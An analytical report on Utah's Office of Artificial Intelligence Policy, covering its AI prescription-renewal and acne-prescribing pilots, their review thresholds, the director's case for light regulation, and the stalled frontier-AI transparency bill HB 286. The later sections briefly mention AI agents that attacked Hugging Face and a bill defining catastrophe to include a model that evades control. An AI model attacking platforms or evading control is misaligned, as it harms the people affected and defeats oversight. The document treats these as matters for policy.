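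The comparison with existing practice is somewhat persuasive, but the Office concedes in the memo that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. Its other main argument, that the formulary already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, is weaker because the Office recommended lab tests in the same memo for several medicines still on the list. For apixaban and two similar drugs that prevent clots, it proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at about day 90, and current lab results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

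The memo also addressed Doctronic's terms of use, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages per claim were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, as TechTarget reported. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without facing the original level of scrutiny. Boyd's slides list Mello as a member of the Office's healthcare advisory group.

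### The federal question

State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah can waive only state rules, so the pilot also depends on the FDA not intervening. The FDA's inaction does not make the practice lawful, and the agency could change its mind.

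The Office points out that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. In phase one, a physician also makes the decision. In later phases, the physician may have approved only the protocol the AI follows, so it is harder to call the renewal that physician's own order.

### What changed, and where Doctronic stands now

The Office tightened the requirements for leaving phase one. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so routine allergy refills could have counted toward ending advance review of blood thinners. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. If the groups match the original formulary's nine classes, moving the whole formulary to phase two would take at least 2,250 prescriptions.

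Doctronic also lost two drugs from its formulary: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The Medical Licensing Board's working group on clinical proposals also followed the dispute. In October 2026 the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Independent auditors are to examine de-identified decision logs and test companies' safeguards.

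Doctronic's first term ended on 24 October 2026, and no announcement of an extension is easy to find. The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it about seven months into the partnership, and there is no public sign that it has moved on since. If the agreement lapsed, the relief ended with it, and Doctronic owed the Office a final report within 30 days. A full 12-month extension would run past the July 2027 repeal date.

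### Why agreement is not the same as safety

Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, must meet numerical targets, which Doctronic's agreement lacks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A physician reviews each of these requests before it reaches the pharmacy. Over the next 1,000 requests, which physicians review afterwards, the rate must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements.

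With 91% agreement, Doctronic would fail the first test badly, at about 22 disagreements in 250 recommendations. The comparison is imperfect, because Legion handles a narrower set of medicines and the two companies may count disagreements differently. Still, it is odd that Doctronic's pilot has the less definite standard when it covers a broader range of medicines.

A sample of 250 is also small for detecting rare errors. Even if physicians found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.2%, or about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. At that rate *p*, the chance of finding none, (1 − *p*)^250, is about 5%. Finding none in all 1,250 cases would lower the bound to about 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. These bounds apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the early ones, and patients who volunteer for a new service may not be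 typical.

Another weakness of the agreement rate is that a physician who reviews the AI's summary may miss what the AI missed. If the software never asks about a recent fall, the reviewer may approve a blood thinner without knowing about it, and the case would count as agreement even though the patient is in danger. The rate also gives a request for one more lab result the same weight as a potentially fatal mistake. And because physicians can stop bad renewals during the first phase, a lack of injuries in that phase is evidence about the AI and its reviewers together, not the AI alone. Measuring safety would require following patients after renewal and comparing their outcomes with those of similar patients who used ordinary clinics.

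### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began allowing AI to issue first prescriptions as well as renewals. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe the initial treatment, in a service that starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Unlike a renewal, which relies on a clinician's earlier diagnosis, this requires the AI to determine whether the patient has acne, how severe it is, and whether treatment is safe.

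The permitted medicines are correspondingly mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

The Office describes three stages of review for such pilots. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. A company can apply to move to weekly, after-the-fact reviews once physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and the AI has missed none of its mandatory stopping points. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. A severe adverse event at any stage pauses the AI's independent prescribing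 and brings back full physician review.

The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, even though the Office considers first prescriptions the greater clinical responsibility. A wrongly prescribed skin cream generally does less harm than a wrongly continued psychiatric drug, which may justify some of the difference. The requirement to miss no stopping points is arguably the better safeguard, because it covers specific dangerous errors that an average could hide.

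Nolla's contract also reflects the dispute over Doctronic's terms of use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla's 12-month trial begins when the product becomes available, not at signing as Doctronic's did, so preparation does not use up trial time.

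### The other clinical agreements

Four more companies have agreements for clinical work. Dentacor's agreement predates Doctronic's announcement, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla joined in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described this group of pilots as covering refills, pelvic floor therapy and acne.

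| Company | What the AI does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dentacor | Helps to diagnose dental conditions from X-rays | Specific dental conditions only |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as antidepressants | No new prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances or antipsychotics; suicidality, mania or pregnancy sends the case to a clinician |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | No new prescriptions, dose changes or controlled substances |
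| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients, screens symptoms and provides pelvic floor therapy plans | Conservative exercises and related care tools only |

In his slides for the Medical Licensing Board, Boyd also asked for help with about 40 new pilot proposals and listed several ideas for long-term regulation. One would treat an AI somewhat like a trainee doctor, with an FDA evaluation, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing enforcement by the Division of Professional Licensing. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, had called in *Health Affairs* for a similar licensing system, arguing that common standards protect patients from unproven practitioners.

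## Boyd's case for light state regulation, and his view of extreme AI risk

The clinical pilots apply an argument Boyd has made since his first months as director. In his view, old rules can keep a useful AI product off the market for reasons unrelated to its real dangers, and legislators who might update those rules lack evidence of how the product behaves. Supervised exemptions can supply some of that evidence, and the Legislature can then pass a narrow law. Boyd does not seem to have set out the whole argument in one place, so this summary draws on interviews, briefings and testimony between 2024 and 2026.

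### From ignorance to narrow laws

The case for light regulation began with the lack of evidence. In August 2024 Boyd and Margaret Busse, then Commerce director, briefed legislators with slides titled *August Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (Utah Office of AI Policy, 2024). The slides included the line "We can't regulate what we don't understand" and described the 2024 Act's rules on disclosure and blame as "A Light Regulatory Approach". They carry both names, so the wording may be Busse's.

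Boyd himself made the case more fully that November, in a *Q&A* with Pluribus News. Several states, mostly Democratic, were then considering broad laws against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Boyd said some states wanted to make AI "basically a regulated industry", and he called this "premature and kind of overreach at this stage". The interviewer pointed out that companies already used AI to screen job applicants and set rents. Boyd sympathised, but he thought existing laws, such as those against employment discrimination, were adequate in many cases, and he worried about killing off an immature technology.

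His answer is incomplete, because a law against discrimination does little to help a rejected applicant who cannot find out how the software ranked her.

Boyd himself used exemptions to gather information. He told Pluribus News that this relief was "not just a pro-business stance", because the state learns from each agreement what a permanent rule should contain.

*Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (Managed Healthcare Executive, March 2026) gives the clearest example of an old rule getting in the way. Dentacor, the dental company in the sandbox, is testing whether hygienists can make certain diagnoses without a dentist. Boyd's hypothesis is that AI now reads X-rays so well that no dentist is needed when the hygienist and the software agree. If he is right, reserving those diagnoses for dentists makes care scarcer without making it safer, but otherwise the rule protects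 patients. Their agreement is much stronger evidence if the hygienist reads the X-ray before seeing the software's answer.

HB 452, on mental health chatbots, is the narrow law at the end of the sequence. Boyd has never argued that the state should only remove obstacles, and he told Pluribus News that Utah sometimes wanted to stop harmful business practices. He cited social media, which grew so large that governments now struggle to control it, and repeated the warning to Government Technology in 2025.

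Social media is an awkward example for a light approach, since it also supports the case for broad, early state rules. Boyd's answer is to "intervene at the right time", but he gives no test for recognising that time. He offers quick studies instead. He expected a typical one to take two to four months, because after a year and a half the industry would have moved on.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

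In 2024 Boyd promised that Utah could make a company's business legal "over the course of a few days", without a year of lobbying. But ElizaChat waited about five months for its agreement, and clinical applicants now face a longer review. The delay is not a serious fault, since a few days would hardly be enough to examine software that renews prescriptions for blood thinners.

He also told Pluribus News that the Office was considering a general safe harbour for AI developers who met responsible standards. Since then, the Legislature seems to have enacted only narrower protections, such as the licensing defence in HB 452.

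Boyd's public emphasis also moved towards protection. In StateScoop's *Utah partnered with a nonprofit to boost its AI governance* (2025), he described a balance of "optimism and caution" and raised the effect of AI companions on families, romance and religious communities. In March 2026 he spoke of letting innovators proceed "while still fulfilling our duty to manage public safety concerns". At a citizens' forum that September, he said he wanted clear, current guidelines for regulated industries and accountability for bad actors, according to KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026).

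These are shifts of emphasis that partly reflect the questions he was asked. His position changed more in his testimony the same month, when he told legislators they could consider reporting requirements for companies that build advanced AI.

### How Busse and Cox make the case

Busse bases her argument more on public trust than on missing evidence. In KSL's *The trust factor*, she said AI faced a "political crisis" and that companies were collecting people's data and making money from it, repeating the business models that had made social media harmful. She expected a massive backlash without public trust. She also said Doctronic's AI would probably be "more thorough" than physicians at renewing prescriptions, but the Office was more cautious about the evidence.

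Governor Cox talks more about children and the proper powers of states. Boyd's work now falls mostly under Cox's Pro-Human AI Initiative, which two cabinet members oversee. Boyd is therefore an official carrying out the governor's policy as well as an academic with his own views, which may explain why he has said little in public on some of the most political questions.

### Why states, and what happens if Washington objects

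Boyd supports a state role mainly because states already regulate the professions. He told Managed Healthcare Executive that Utah has its own laws on professional practice and what each profession may do. Those laws affect an AI that diagnoses or prescribes, whether or not Congress passes an AI statute.

The Utah Office of AI Policy was considering what should replace them as early as 2024. Its *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) compared three ways to regulate a therapy chatbot. The state could treat it like a licensed human, who must train, work under supervision and stay within a defined scope; like a medical device, which may need clinical trials and monitoring after sale; or like software, which relies mostly on voluntary good practice. The "digital residency" that Boyd later suggested to the Medical Licensing Board borrows from the first two.

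Federal politicians have tried to restrict state AI laws. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a budget bill with a 10-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to look for burdensome state laws, according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026).

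No printed statement by Boyd for or against either measure is easy to find. Other Utah Republicans were less reticent:

- Cox agreed that a "hodgepodge" of state laws would hold the country back, but said a moratorium should not sacrifice Utah's approach, which does not tell companies how to develop their models, in KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*.
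- Representative Paul Cutler, who sponsored the 2026 rewrite of the sandbox, joined Cox in defending state regulation after the December order, as KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* reported.
- Senator Kirk Cullimore thought the order would not stop Utah from governing how AI deals with consumers, according to Cabrera (2025), in *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*.

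Pluribus News opened its second Q&A with Boyd, in January 2026, by suggesting that Utah's light regulation might keep the state out of conflict with Trump. Within weeks, the White House was opposing a Utah bill.

### The frontier transparency bill

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, sponsored HB 286, which concerned frontier models, the most powerful general AI systems. The substitute version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) placed its main duties on developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million.

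Those companies would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as help with a biological weapon, an AI-run cyberattack or a model that evades control. Companies with large chatbots likely to attract children would have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

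Boyd's Office would have received reports of safety incidents within 15 days, and quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies were using internally. It would also have recommended changes to the law each year. The bill provided no money for this. The first yearly report would have been due by 1 November 2027, four months after the Office is set to expire.

A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the bill's presenters and several child-safety campaigners among its supporters. The industry group TechNet and the Abundance Institute opposed it. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute had earlier praised HB 452.

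On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Days later the Utah House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). BillTrack50 records that on 6 March the Utah House filed it among the bills not passed.

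House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state telling the federal government what to do on national security (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*). The bill's text gives limited support to that worry, because it regulated companies, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let developers withhold details for national security. Fiefia defended the bill by saying that companies would explain their safety plans and report incidents, without interference in how they built their models. By that description, the bill fits Utah's light approach quite well.

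No public position from the Office is easy to find, and the committee minutes list no speaker from it. KSL described HB 286 as independent of the Pro-Human AI Initiative, which was promoting bills on deepfakes and AI companions. The sponsor of a deepfake bill credited collaboration with the Office. The AI companion bill passed the House 68–1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

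### The hearing of 15 September 2026

Six months later, the Business and Labor Interim Committee, to which Boyd reports each year, discussed extreme AI risk. By then, AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and prominent AI executives had called for a global slowdown. KSL reported in *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* that Boyd seemed somewhat surprised to be discussing human extinction at an otherwise mundane meeting.

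Boyd said it was reasonable to think it "dangerous to have entities around that are way, way more capable than humans". But he said AI's capabilities, though advancing rapidly, were "not there right now" and did not yet pose a real extinction-level risk. He said his office was not recommending an "extinction threat plan" for the state, and he considered it prudent to watch for now.

Representative Ken Ivory, a Republican, was surprised that Boyd was not more worried. Ivory had been listening to podcasts about existential danger from AI and asked what the state should be doing. Boyd replied that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity but was probably far enough off that "no one really knows what to do that far ahead right now".

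Boyd gives two reasons for holding off. AI's current lack of capability is the better one, because a plan written for unknown systems might be useless. Not knowing what to do is a weaker reason, because a study by the learning laboratory would commit the state to very little.

For the nearer term, Boyd suggested that legislators could consider requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and could protect whistleblowers. The recent hacking incidents involved models that the public could not use, so he thought transparency was the best way to monitor them. He added that "no one really knows" whether companies had disclosed all the problems.

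That admission strengthens Ivory's challenge. If companies may not have disclosed everything, the state cannot be sure that dangerous capabilities are absent, and it can monitor only what companies choose to publish. Boyd's wait-and-see policy therefore needs a reporting requirement.

Senator Dan McCay, also a Republican, doubted that government would "make things better". He feared that oversight could make American laboratories fall behind Chinese ones, and said companies already faced legal consequences if their technology caused harm. The point about legal consequences is a serious argument for ordinary harms, but liability applies after the harm is done, and it deters less when the damage would exceed what a company could pay.

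Cox had written an open letter to Congress the day before. The letter, described in KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*, went further than Boyd's suggestions, although Cox said he was not seeking a moratorium. Trump said the same day that the country already had enough guardrails.

| Measure | Boyd's suggestions | Cox's letter | HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act | Utah Legislature | Congress | Utah Legislature |
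| Reporting | Capabilities; he also said many people consider incident reports important | Mandatory reports of safety incidents | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | None reported | Independent evaluation of frontier models | Companies describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Sales to China | None reported | Block necessary components | None |

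Boyd's suggestions closely resemble parts of HB 286, the bill that the House set aside in February. They are not an endorsement of the bill, and KSL did not report that he mentioned it. Fiefia said after the session that he would keep refining the proposal, and legislators can return to it in January 2027.

### Objections to the sandbox

The testimony also exposed a limit of the sandbox. A pilot shows how a finished product performs with customers in Utah, but little about what a new model can do inside the company developing it, before anyone sells it. A developer also needs no exemption from Utah to train a model. The Office has no evident reply to this objection, and Boyd's call for transparency comes close to conceding it. The criteria that the Office's laboratory uses to choose topics also steer it away from this subject, since they favour issues with local impact and a size that suits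 its resources.

Even among finished products, companies largely decide what the state gets to test, because a company seeks relief when a rule blocks its plans. The maker of a harmful but legal AI companion has no reason to apply, so the sandbox may never produce evidence about that product. The Office can study such products through its learning agenda instead, as its interest in companions shows, but without the monthly data that an agreement provides.

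The conservative Foundation for American Innovation supports Utah's experiment, but its *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) warns that company-by-company deals risk preferential treatment and involve too much paperwork to expand easily. It recommends that states eventually grant relief to any product that meets a performance benchmark. Utah's published contracts and scoring rubric make favouritism easier to spot, but the Office does not appear to have answered the proposal. Choosing the right thing for a benchmark to measure would also be hard, as the dispute over Doctronic's agreement rate shows.

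Another difficulty is that one office both promotes AI and supervises it. The learning laboratory's duties under the Utah Code include both studying the risks of AI and encouraging its responsible deployment, and the 2024 slides list attracting innovative companies alongside protecting consumers. An office that needs successful pilots may be slow to call one a failure. Boyd told StateScoop that the Office was not acting only "for the sake of innovation" and had to earn people's trust, but that good intention is not a safeguard. The Division of Professional Licensing must co-sign clinical agreements, but it belongs to the same Department of Commerce as the Office. The outside evaluators that Utah announced in October 2026 are a better safeguard, provided they can publish unwelcome findings.

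The Office also has a small staff. Boyd and two colleagues told a court committee in January 2026 that it had five full-time employees, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). It has since reported about 40 new pilot proposals. Boyd conceded in 2024 that states would always lack the expertise of large federal agencies, but said unpaid experts made his office "way overpowered" for its size. He told Government Technology that good advice was "shockingly easy" to get. Volunteers can improve a draft law, but they are less dependable for checking several companies' safety data every month, and some may have interests of their own. The Office is allowed to charge registration fees but had not done so by January because it judged there was too little activity to justify a billing system, which may no longer be true with about 40 proposals.

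Utah has at least attracted participants to its AI sandbox, which has produced seven or more agreements. At least ten states created sandboxes for financial technology, but most struggled to attract applicants, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025). Several had admitted no companies by late 2021, when Britain's had admitted more than 100.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who has interviewed Boyd for the podcast *Scaling Laws*, thinks state sandboxes cannot succeed alone. In The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025), he argued that technology companies often follow the strictest state's law everywhere, so California and New York can undo what Utah permits. He wants Congress to shield companies that join a qualifying sandbox. His argument is strong for an AI lab that releases one model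 nationwide but weaker for prescription renewals, because a company can serve Utah patients under Utah's licensing rules without offering the service in California.

### Who has copied Utah

Boyd predicted in November 2024 that several more states might create similar offices within a year. Pluribus News reported that by then the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, had written one inspired by Utah's approach. Few states, if any, appear to have enacted it.

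Sandboxes have spread somewhat further. Frazier names Texas alongside Utah, and according to Citizen Portal, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester cited a Delaware pilot at a US Senate hearing. Neither example shows that a state copied Utah's law, and a state can have a sandbox without an office that also studies AI and recommends legislation. Boyd's office has also worked with agencies in Maine and South Carolina, but on methods for evaluating AI tools.

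People who agree on little else have approved of Utah's approach. The hosts of a podcast for AI sceptics interviewed Boyd in May 2026 and hoped the approach would spread (mathbabe, *AI Skeptics*, 2026).

The most ambitious imitation of Utah's sandbox is Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies request two-year waivers of federal rules under written agreements, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*. The advocacy group Digital Liberty says in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* that he modelled it on Utah's legislation. In April 2026, Cullimore and US Representative Mike Kennedy also backed a federal version, Deseret News reported. A federal sandbox could waive rules that Utah cannot, including the FDA requirements that could still affect Doctronic.
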